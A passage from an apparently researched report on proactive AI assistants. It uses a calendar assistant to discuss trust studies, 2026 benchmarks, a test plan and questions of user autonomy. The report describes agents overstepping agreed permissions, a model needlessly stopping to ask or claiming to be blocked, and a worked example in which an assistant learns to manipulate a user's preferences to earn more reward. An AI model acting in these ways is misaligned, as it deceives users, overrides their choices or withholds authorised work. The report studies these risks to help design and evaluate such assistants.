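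These two figures exaggerate the contrast a little, because the alternative to the flawed overnight work was making the material from scratch, and most people would rather fix a draft. But when participants judged the same work done immediately or overnight, acceptance was still 67.7 percentage points higher for overnight. They preferred to wait in 64.4 percent of cases even when immediate help interrupted nothing and took ten minutes to review.

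For the questions about trust, participants read logs of four simulated weeks and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was always correct. In one log, the user wants to confirm every language review session before the agent adds it to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first, but on day 4 it adds a session to a free slot without asking and tells the user afterwards. Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent departed from the agreed behaviour and rose by 1.27 when the agent resumed it. When the agent lapsed only once, in the middle of the week, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated its final action as highly appropriate.

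The 1.86 points cover needless questions as well as oversteps, because some agents kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead. In a separate comparison, people minded oversteps more. Participants chose between an agent that did complete work but went further or less far than agreed, and one that kept to the agreement but left out a detail. They chose the one that kept to the agreement in 68.3 percent of comparisons when the user required approval, but in only 15 percent when the user had delegated the action. If it is unclear whether a calendar may act, it should therefore ask, since users seem more willing to forgive an unnecessary question than an overstep.

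How far these ratings apply to real use is uncertain. Participants spent about 40 to 60 minutes on the whole survey and didn't experience the consequences of the agents' actions, such as losing a free evening or having to correct a draft. They also seem to have judged mainly whether the agent followed instructions. When two agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that matched the fictional user's wishes about as often when they personally disagreed with those wishes (90.6 percent) as when they agreed (85.7 percent). The survey also showed them every overstep. A real user may never notice that an agent declined a meeting for her, in which case her trust will stay high only because she missed the overstep.

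### Why the AI judges were lenient

Two AI models rated how far a user would trust each agent in the simulation. They rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence, although it matched the user's preferred depth only about half the time. Their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with capability but only 0.23 with depth.

The wording of the judges' instructions probably explains part of this. The judges rated understandability, competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith in the agent's future performance, but were not asked whether the agent had permission. An agent that books the right session without asking, then clearly reports what it did, can score well on most of that list. The human participants had the same five aspects as guidance, but after each trust rating they were also asked whether the agent had been right to ask first or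 go ahead, so by day 4 they knew to consider this.

People and the AI judges also rated different material. In the logs that people read, the only mistake an agent could make was overstepping its permissions. The AI judges rated runs in which agents also misread records and left work unfinished, so large differences in competence may have obscured the oversteps. Having the judges rate the same logs as the people would show how much of the gap comes from the judges themselves.

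The two AI judges agreed closely on which combinations deserved more trust, with a correlation of 0.98, but they could easily make the same mistakes because they worked from the same instructions. A team can instead use ordinary code to compare each action in the log with the authorisation in force at the time.

### Other benchmarks from 2026

In a simulation, the designers decide when the user needs help. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses more than 500 hours of recorded real computer use, mostly by students. It treats the moments when people turned to an AI tool as the moments when they needed help, and tests whether models can predict them from the previous five minutes. With prompting alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy, 64.4 percent. It identified 81.1 percent of the moments when people needed help, and when it predicted that someone needed help,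 it was right 60.8 percent of the time.

Those figures imply that about half of the test moments called for help and that the model offered help in roughly 52 percent of the rest. If people needed help in only 5 percent of moments, as in the example above, about 7.5 percent of its offers would be welcome. This is probably too pessimistic, since the researchers deliberately chose moments that didn't call for help but resembled those that did, and left out easy cases such as inactivity. The models are also old.

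Training on 741 real examples raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 57.3 to 74.0 percent, compared with 62.1 percent after training on the same number of synthetic ones. But people who open a chatbot have already noticed that they need help, so the labels can't be used to identify needs they overlooked, or times when they wanted an answer but would have hated an interruption.

*π-Bench* (2026) covers 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Most sessions start with a brief request that leaves out something the user cares about, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session. The proactivity score is the share of these unstated needs that the agent meets by itself or uncovers with a well-aimed question. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed slightly more of the work. The score doesn't fall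 when an agent makes unwanted suggestions, so it measures how well an agent fills gaps in a request but is little help in judging when an agent should speak unprompted.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to everyday situations where nobody has asked for help and silence can be the right answer. Twenty people judged 8,000 responses from ten models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9 percent of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.8 percent. Of the rejected responses, 61 percent came too early or went too far.

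A test of unrequested help needs to give credit for acceptable silences as well as acceptable interventions. At the same 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened much more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gained it 5.9 percentage points in acceptable interventions but lost it 20.7 points in acceptable silences. A test that counted only acceptable interventions would have ranked Pro higher, even though Flash did better overall.

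The judges also penalised small oversteps. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". A Qwen model sent exactly that, and the judge accepted it. Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the judge called excessive. Each response had only one judge, so the scores don't show how often people would disagree about such cases.

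The newest results come from *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated company at Microsoft to test whether 17 models could find and finish 120 tasks that nobody had assigned to them directly. The models had access to employees' mail, chats and files. Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 0.698 out of 1. It averaged 12 false alarms per run, compared with 53 for Opus 5, and never took on a request meant for a colleague.

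The overall score excludes false alarms, which Chen and colleagues report separately. Grok 4.7 came fourth overall even though it reopened 68 finished requests per run. An employee whose assistant kept answering old emails would probably rank the model lower.

GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite problem. It found 98.9 percent of the tasks, more than any other model, but in 41 percent of those it attempted, it stopped to ask or said it was blocked. This counted against it because the simulated company had authorised every action in advance. Some of its questions were clearly unnecessary. For example, it asked for more material to do a job that Opus 5.5 could do with what was there. But stopping to ask would be right for a calendar assistant that has no permission to decline invitations.

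| Benchmark | Where the need comes from | Credit for rightly doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Proactivity-Gym, Oh and colleagues | Scripted events and simulated users | Yes, in cases where the need has passed |
| ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues | Moments when real people turned to AI | Yes, but about half the moments call for help |
| *π-Bench* | Gaps in a simulated user's request | No |
| HALO, Pei and colleagues | Constructed everyday situations | Yes |
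| AutoBuddy-Bench, Chen and colleagues | Requests in a simulated workplace | Only in the separate precision score |

Of these, *ProEvent* (2026) comes closest to testing the calendar directly, because it tests whether an agent can keep track of a user's upcoming events from chats. Overlapping conversations and irrelevant messages made this much harder for the models. A calendar that has the user's plans wrong will make bad offers, however well it judges when to make them.

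### Effects over months

The benchmarks mostly judge single responses or short simulated periods, so they can't show how a person reacts to the fortieth suggestion. Researchers discussed this gap in March 2026 at a workshop held with CHIIR, a conference on how people find and use information. In *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) list qualities that accuracy and task completion don't measure. They also warn against treating engagement as success, since people may use a system more without being better off.

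The workshop report names these qualities but doesn't provide tested ways to measure them. For the calendar, a team could start with the following.

| Missing measure | Possible evidence for the calendar |
|---|---|
| Appropriate initiative | Whether she wanted help, asked for a sample of both offers and silences |
| Timing | How long she takes to return to what she was doing |
| Contestability | How many wrong rules she finds and manages to change |
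| Cognitive burden | Minutes a week spent reading, correcting and repairing |
| Trust calibration | Whether she checks more carefully where the calendar makes more mistakes |
| Effects over time | The same person's workload, missed meetings and reliance after one and three months |

Standard questionnaires won't show whether unrequested help is worth having. Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers have validated two common ones, the System Usability Scale and the User Experience Questionnaire, only on systems that wait for the user. Someone might rate a calendar as very easy to use because it never asks her anything, even before declining a meeting for her.

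Long studies are rare. None of the 13 datasets and studies that Tang and colleagues compare in their survey follows individual people's outcomes over time. One ran in real classrooms for a semester with 1,508 students, but it kept their sessions anonymous, so its researchers couldn't tell whether a particular student was learning more by the end or just depending more on the system.

### A test plan for the calendar assistant

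The team should begin in shadow mode, in which the calendar predicts and records what it would do while the user answers every invitation herself. This keeps the calendar from mistaking its own refusals for hers. One person's Friday invitations are too few for a test, so the team needs volunteers with different habits, including some whose routines have recently changed. For every invitation, the log should contain:

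- the prediction and the evidence behind it, including when the calendar stayed silent;
- the permission in force at the time;
- the options available, the one the calendar chose, and the probability with which it chose it;
- whether the user saw a draft, and whether she sent, edited, ignored or rejected it;
- the time she spent on it, and any apology or correction that followed;
- the versions of the model and the software.

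A team that knows the probability of each choice can estimate how a different policy would have performed. Suppose the calendar showed drafts for a random quarter of the borderline invitations. To estimate the result of always showing a draft, the team gives each of those outcomes four times its normal weight (1 divided by 0.25). Tang and colleagues explain that this method can't evaluate an action the calendar never took, and that the simple version treats each decision as separate. However, a bad draft on Monday may change how the user reacts on Tuesday.

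Next, the team should test whether offering drafts is better than waiting to be asked, because a system can predict a problem accurately and still make things worse by stepping in. For each routine invitation, the calendar randomly either shows a draft or does nothing unless the user asks for one. Both versions need the same model and the same access to her data. Otherwise an improvement might come from better information, as it may have in one of the programming experiments described earlier. The team compares the time she spends with each version and asks her a week later whether she still stands by her reply.

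To detect slow changes, the team should randomly assign each volunteer to receive drafts either on request or unrequested for three months. Randomising single invitations can't reveal these changes because the same person sees both versions. With the volunteers' consent, the team can also plant a few wrong drafts in both the first and third months and count how many the volunteers catch. The calendar must block any planted draft that a volunteer approves.

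The team shouldn't randomise sending, because a wrong refusal would reach someone who never volunteered for the test. It can use the shadow records instead. With the Friday utilities, sending at once is better than drafting only if the user wants to refuse at least 89.5 percent of the time. If the true figure for a class of invitations is 95 percent, the team needs roughly 60 predictions before the 95 percent confidence interval lies above 89.5 percent. The team also needs about 300 predicted refusals in a row with none addressed to a client or another excluded sender to be 95 percent confident that such errors would make up fewer than one refusal in 100.

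The team should set its limits before it sees any results.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A refusal goes out without authorisation | Stop all sending until the team has found and fixed the cause |
| The confidence interval for correct refusals reaches below 89.5% | Don't deploy sending; keep to drafts |
| Users want half or fewer of the drafts they see | Stop unrequested drafts; offer them on request |
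| Reviewing and repairing takes longer than the drafts save | Withdraw the feature |
| Volunteers catch clearly fewer planted errors in the third month | Don't deploy any feature that relies on their approval for safety |

The first limit allows no exceptions, because the calendar can check its permission before it sends anything, even when its prediction of what the user wants is uncertain. The other limits need to be checked separately for users whose habits have changed. If 95 users in 100 keep their old routine, the average can look excellent even if the calendar declines the wrong meeting every Friday for the other five.

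## Judging the effect on the user's own autonomy

A calendar assistant could meet every limit in that test plan and still leave its user less in charge of her life. Suppose she authorised every meeting refusal it sent, each one matched the answer she would have given that day, and checking them took less time than writing them. After a year she may realise that she has stopped going to Friday meetings without ever deciding to. Whether she has lost anything depends on what personal autonomy requires, and philosophers and psychologists give different answers.

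### What self-direction requires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* observes that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop craving it. If he takes the drug, he does what he wants in one sense but acts on a desire he rejects. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. This is the idea behind an endorsed preference. A calendar that declines a Friday meeting may satisfy the user's desire to skip it and still conflict with her wishes, if she would rather be someone who goes.

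Manipulation can also lead people to endorse something, so Dworkin required that the reflection itself be free of it. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher uses a broader list of conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which a choice is autonomous if the person has reasons she can understand, enough worthwhile options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. A calendar that offers only "accept" and "decline" might not provide enough options because it leaves out "propose Monday".

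Relational accounts hold that a person's capacity for self-direction grows out of her relationships and continues to depend on them, so she does not work out her values alone. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) gives the example of Māori models of health, which treat shared accountability and ties between generations as conditions of a good life. On a relational view, the refusals matter partly because they affect the user's working relationships. Colleagues who never see her on Fridays may stop telling her things she needs to know to make good decisions.

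Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, is the easiest of these accounts to use in a study because researchers have questionnaires for it. According to the theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to stay motivated and well. Piumsomboon explains that autonomy means acting in ways one endorses, competence means being effective and improving, and relatedness means connection and belonging. Someone who gladly relies on an assistant can therefore have much more autonomy than someone who presses every button herself under pressure.

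| Account | Skipping every Friday meeting is a problem if |
|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | She would reject the habit on reflection, or endorses it only because of manipulation |
| Raz's conditions | She can't understand the reasons for it, lacks good alternatives, or is under pressure |
| Relational accounts | It weakens relationships she depends on |
| Self-determination theory | She feels driven to it, gets worse at her work, or feels cut off |

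### What researchers have measured

A company that claims its calendar "increases user autonomy" could mean several different things. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022 and found that only 58 explicitly defined autonomy or agency. Most papers (122) considered whether the user carries out an action, and 99 considered whether she makes the decision. Fewer considered whether the outcome fits her values (41) or how technology shapes those values (24). Some papers treated autonomy as independence from other people, while about as many emphasised dependence on them.

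The calendar can do well on one of these meanings and badly on another. If the user has to click "send" on every refusal, she carries out the action but may not have thought about the decision. If she approves a rule once and never clicks again, she has made a decision but doesn't carry it out herself. In either case, the refusals may not fit her values.

Bennett and colleagues also distinguish feeling in control from being in control. In two of the studies they review, electrodes moved people's muscles before they could react on their own. Delaying the stimulation slightly made people feel more strongly that they had acted, even though the machine still moved them first. In another study, a company let workers schedule their own tasks, which left them with extra stress and unpaid work and led them to skip toilet breaks. Users' survey reports of feeling in control are therefore weak evidence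 that they are in control.

The effect on autonomy also depends on the time period considered. People sometimes give up control for an hour to gain it over a year, for example by blocking distracting websites. Only about a quarter of the papers considered both short episodes and longer periods, and none compared outcomes such as well-being before and after use or tracked them in a long study. Much of what follows therefore relies on argument and on evidence from related systems.

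### Entrenching a habit the user wants to break

Suppose the user learns that her team settles its budget on Friday afternoons and decides to start attending again. On Thursday evening she is tired, an invitation arrives with a polite refusal already written, and she presses "send". The calendar has made it easier to act on a desire she wants to be rid of, and it has recorded another refusal.

Drafting a refusal favors declining, because it removes most of the effort of declining and none of the effort of going. Old habits already take little effort, and new ones take a good deal at first. A rule that the system may learn only from approved actions would not help, because the user approved this refusal.

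Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a more general version of the problem, which they call lock-in. A system that learns what someone wants at the start and then optimises for it may keep them from coming to want something else. In one of their examples, a user of a therapy chatbot endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns his preferences and encourages those patterns, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept his preferences from changing.

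Researchers have begun to test whether models keep up when people's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a simulated user who used to like emotional support in the form of stories but, after several events in her life, prefers a step-by-step plan. The model must choose between five replies that would all suit the moment, one of which follows her old preference. This is a useful test of whether a system notices a change. However, someone trying to break a habit may show no change in behaviour for the system to notice.

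One can also overestimate how often people change. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave, and 92 percent agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. This suggests that a system need not keep asking its users about everything. But people can easily agree with their own earlier words, and a view about how chatbots should behave is rather different from a habit of skipping meetings.

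The most persuasive reply to the worry about entrenchment is that the same record could help her change. The calendar can predict quite accurately when the old habit will return, which is when a reminder of her new intention would be most useful. On Fridays, it could show her the agenda instead of drafting a refusal. Danaher reports a similar benefit from his bank's budgeting software, which tracked his spending, gave him advice and led him to save more. For this to work, the user needs a way to tell the calendar that she wants to change a habit, since her behaviour won't show it.

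### When a prompt becomes manipulation

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or greatly changing the incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts the fruit in front of the cake. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for a personalised nudge that keeps adjusting to the person's behaviour, sends data back to its designer, and draws on patterns found across all the other users. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) contrasts a speed hump, which slows ambulances along with everybody else, with Google Maps, which suggests a route to one driver and recalculates it when she ignores the suggestion.

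A calendar could learn that its user accepts most invitations she sees at ten in the morning and declines most of those she sees at five. It could use this pattern to show her important invitations when she is alert, or to get whichever answer suits the company, and both uses would look the same to her. Yeung deliberately leaves out systems that make the decision themselves, so the idea applies to a calendar that suggests refusals but not to one that sends them.

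Piumsomboon summarises three philosophical accounts of what makes an influence manipulative. The influence may bypass a person's reasoning, trick her into a false belief or another faulty state of mind, or put pressure on her that falls short of force. The calendar would bypass the user's reasoning if it saved a question until she was too tired to think about it. It would trick her if it reported that "most people have declined" when only two had. It would pressure her if it asked again every hour until she gave in.

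A practical test is whether the prompt would still work if it came with an honest explanation. Yeung imagines a cafeteria that puts up a sign explaining why the healthy food is at the front. The sign makes the nudge less deceptive but probably also less effective, since another critic writes that such techniques "work best in the dark". "You declined 18 of the last 20 Friday invitations" passes this test because it is itself the explanation. A prompt fails if its honest explanation would be "We are asking at five because you usually say no at five". The test catches tricks and hidden timing but misses pressure, because an hourly reminder can work even when its purpose is obvious, so a team also has to limit how often the calendar repeats a prompt.

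No presentation is neutral, as defenders of nudging point out, since one button has to come first. But the designer still chooses whose interests decide the order, and a company can write down its reason for each choice and let outsiders check it. Another objection is that Yeung argues that hypernudges are powerful without measuring their effect. Her main example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether their own posts would become more cheerful or gloomier. The experiment was rightly controversial, but the average effect on what people wrote was tiny.

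More recently, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases of the most common type, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some people repeatedly asked Claude for messages to send to a romantic partner and appeared to send them word for word. A few regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". An assistant that drafts a user's personal replies unasked could easily produce the same regret.

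Sharma and colleagues could mostly measure only the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Their most important finding for a designer is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained its assistant on immediate approval could therefore reward behaviour that users would later regret.

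### Gaining by changing what people want

A system that learns from approval can raise its score by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which the user's preferences may change and the system can influence how. A calendar example with made-up scores illustrates the result.

Suppose an assistant earns a score from 0 to 10 each week for how satisfied its user is. She enjoys some Friday meetings and not others, so the assistant often guesses wrong about which ones she wants to attend, and it averages 6. Instead, it could spend four weeks sending her articles about how meetings waste time. The articles irritate her, so she gives it a 3 each week. By the fifth week the articles have convinced her, and she wants to skip every meeting. That is easy to arrange, so she gives it a 9 from then on.

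Over 12 weeks, helping her as she is earns 12 × 6 = 72 points, while changing her first earns 4 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 84. The two strategies tie at eight weeks, and changing her earns more over any longer period. The assistant can therefore come to manipulate her without being programmed to, just by learning which behaviour earns the most points over a long enough period.

If the assistant should satisfy her real preferences, somebody has to choose which ones are real. Suppose that skipping every meeting deserves only a 2 by her original standards, but that after her change of mind she is grateful for the articles and would give all 12 weeks a 9.

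| Whose preferences count | Help her as she is | Change her first |
|---|---|---|
| Hers each week, as they are at the time | 72 | 84 |
| Her earlier ones throughout | 72 | 28 |
| Her later ones throughout | 72 | 108 |

Using her earlier preferences protects her from this kind of influence, but it also holds her to those preferences even if she has good reasons to change them. Using her later preferences gives the assistant the strongest incentive to persuade her. A third option is to use the preferences she would have on reflection, as Frankfurt and Dworkin might suggest. But somebody must decide what she reflects on, for how long and with whose help, and each decision can change the result.

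The scores alone don't determine which choice is right. Suppose the user was exhausted, had always been afraid to say no, and now spends Friday afternoons with her daughter. The scores could all stay the same, but the articles would look more like good advice than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

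Serving a person's earlier preferences can change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he would then dislike.

One of the eight objectives in Carroll and colleagues' paper suggests a workable rule for the calendar. The system may influence a person only if every version of her that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as what would have happened had the system done nothing. In the example, the earlier and later user would both be glad to be rid of spam invitations, so the calendar can deal with those. They disagree about Friday meetings, so it should leave those alone. Carroll and colleagues warn that the rule can forbid almost everything when the versions disagree a lot,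 but a calendar that does nothing about a few disputed meetings is still useful.

Their result shows what a training method rewards. It does not show that any calendar on sale has learned to do this. An assistant trained only to predict the user's next reply is not rewarded for changing her over several months. The danger is greater if a company trains its assistant to increase satisfaction or subscriptions over a long period. Rewarding short-term results is not always safe either, since clickbait gets clicks immediately.

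There is some direct evidence that regular use changes what people say they want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The team, which included Pattie Maes and worked with OpenAI, assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

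| Daily conversations | Would choose AI to discuss personal issues, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Topics of their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily use alone made little difference, and the change came with conversations that could become personal. A calendar that sorts invitations may therefore change its user less than an agent that also discusses her career. The trial by Shi and colleagues measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they turned to, and it can't show whether the change was bad. Some participants may have found the AI better at such conversations than they had expected.

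An assistant can also change people's goals by acting. AI Singapore's *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (2024), which summarises a long study by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, makes this point about assistants that book holidays and manage people's social time. If an assistant keeps every Friday free and the user fills the time with something she enjoys, she may come to want free Fridays without any persuasion.

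*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. The designer estimates how the preferences would develop with the system and under a reference policy, measures the distance between the two at each point in time, and caps the total. For the calendar, the volunteers who receive drafts only on request could provide the comparison. This works well for detecting a large shift, but someone still has to decide how large a shift is acceptable, because no experiment can determine that.

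### Losing skill and standing

An assistant that prepares work unasked may also make people feel less competent. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this in two experiments in which full-time US workers imagined preparing a client presentation. In one, 761 people read that they had either asked for help or received an unrequested message, from ChatGPT or a colleague. In the other, 571 people imagined a PowerPoint AI add-on that helped on request, offered to help, or produced a draft without asking. Participants rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves, using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

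| Experiment | Help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| 1 | Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| 1 | AI, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| 1 | AI, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| 2 | AI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| 2 | AI, offered unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| 2 | AI, provided unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening in both experiments, but the effect was small when the helper was an AI. Harari and Amir report effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the type of help explains after setting aside other factors. In the first experiment, that share was 6.1 percent overall, 6.9 percent for the colleague and 0.8 percent for the AI. In the second, it was 2.2 percent across the three conditions. Average threat was fairly low in every condition.

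The difference between offering help and providing it was not significant. A confirmation button may therefore do little for a user who feels that the software treats her as unable to cope, although it still lets her stop unwanted actions. People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help or use the tool again. But the researchers did not vary the feeling of threat directly, so something else could explain that link.

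These were also imagined situations. A presentation displays a person's ability, which declining a meeting usually doesn't, and the feeling might fade or grow with daily use. Harari and Amir suggest that software could praise the user's work before offering to improve it. This is reasonable if the praise is true, but praise given whether or not it is true is a way to make the user less wary, which is a small case of the manipulation described above.

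Losing a skill is different from feeling less competent. Danaher discusses the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that people remember and understand things better when they have to work at them, so assistance makes people remember and understand less. In one experiment, people who solved a logic puzzle with on-screen hints were faster at first. Those without hints later solved it with fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

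Danaher accepts that people will get worse at tasks they hand over, but thinks this is often harmless. He no longer tries to track his spending in his head, a task he finds boring and was never good at. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS. They make an exception for skills people need to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them and act on it.

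Deciding which meetings to attend may well be one of those skills. A manager who has done it for 20 years can probably hand over the routine cases safely. Someone in her first job is still learning what her colleagues do and how to turn down a senior one politely, and she may never acquire the skill if software decides for her from the start. She may also lose standing with other people. Danaher mentions a best man who pays somebody else to write his speech. Most meetings don't need that kind of personal attention, but a friend's invitation to a leaving party might.

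### What people gain by delegating

The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things people can do without thinking about them. Danaher applies this idea to AI assistants, arguing that because attention is limited, spending less of it on trivial choices leaves more for important ones. The argument assumes that people will use the freed attention well, though not necessarily for intellectual work. Danaher also cites research suggesting that shortages of money or time take up so much of people's attention that they think less clearly about everything else. An assistant that handles forms and reminders might therefore help most when somebody is already struggling.

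His rule is to avoid AI assistance when the task is valuable in itself, when losing the skill would affect much of a person's life, and when the practical benefit is small. By this standard, most users can safely delegate routine refusals. The user should have the main say in what counts as valuable, since some people enjoy tasks that others find boring.

For people with disabilities the gain can be much larger. Ageing and accessibility was the most common subject in Bennett and colleagues' review, with 33 papers, and in those papers autonomy often meant practical things such as getting around, communicating and living at home. Someone who finds typing painful might use the calendar's drafts to answer her own invitations instead of asking a carer to read her mail. She would depend more on software but less on her carer's time, and would have more privacy.

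However, they don't always want things done for them. Some of the studies found that people in supported living kept a stronger sense of themselves when they did activities on their own, and that they could feel less in control when they made the decisions but didn't take part. People with mild memory problems sometimes accepted a block on risky websites because it let them keep using the internet alone. A good assistant would let such a user choose which tasks to keep doing herself, even if she does them slowly. It should also not rely on her to catch its mistakes, because the people who gain most from its help may find this hardest.

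### Consent to being observed

All of these benefits require observation, because a system can't learn habits it doesn't record. Even a calendar that never sends anything has to read invitations, replies and perhaps the messages around them. An assessor should therefore consider observation even if the user welcomes every suggestion.

Companies usually ask users to agree to a privacy policy. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every policy they encounter would take users 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. Even a careful reader would find it hard to judge the risk, since the harm may come from combining pieces of data that seem harmless separately. A policy short enough to read leaves out details that matter. A company that looks for new patterns in old data also can't say in advance everything it will use the data for.

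A user who connects her email may think she is only letting the calendar look up the time of a meeting. The calendar could also store what it infers about her, use those inferences to choose when to prompt her, and act on them. These are separate permissions, and she could sensibly grant the first and refuse the rest. Yeung adds that consent to the use of one's data does not include consent to be deceived with it. If the company later wants to use the Friday record to estimate how likely she is to leave her job, it should ask her again.

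The people who write to the user haven't agreed to let the system use their messages. Suppose a colleague replies that he can't meet on Friday afternoons because he is having chemotherapy. He told her so that she would choose another day. If the calendar stores his treatment schedule and uses it to rank his messages, it is using his information in a way he didn't expect, and the user can't consent for him. This violates what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the standard that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which somebody shared it.

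Demanding consent from every sender would be unreasonable. People have long accepted that a secretary may open an executive's mail and that spam filters scan everybody's. The calendar goes further if it builds a lasting record of people who aren't its users. A company can largely avoid this by having the calendar read messages only for the task at hand, without storing inferences about the sender. The company can also tell correspondents when software wrote a reply and give them a way to reach the user directly.

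### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can put the following questions to the company. The bad answers are ones that a well-meaning team might easily give.

| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
| Which learned habits has the user said she wants to keep? | "Her behaviour shows what she wants." |
| How can she tell the system that she is trying to break one? | "It will adapt once she changes." |
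| What does training reward, and over what period? | "Long-term satisfaction", with no check on whether her standards have moved |
| Would each prompt still work if it explained why she is seeing it now? | "Users don't need that much detail." |
| When her earlier and later wishes conflict, which does the system follow, and who chose that? | "We just follow the data." |
| How have users' preferences changed compared with those of similar people who got help only on request? | "Satisfaction rises every quarter." |
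| Which skills might she lose or never learn, and would she mind? | "She can always switch it off." |
| What does the system keep about people who write to her? | "The user accepted our terms." |

The assessor should also talk to users, including some who have switched the assistant off. If the assistant has changed what people want, those who still use it will probably be satisfied whether or not the change was good for them. A few current users could also go without it for a month and answer every invitation themselves. If the woman in the example accepts two Friday meetings during that month and is glad she went, the team should ask her whether she still wants the Friday rule.
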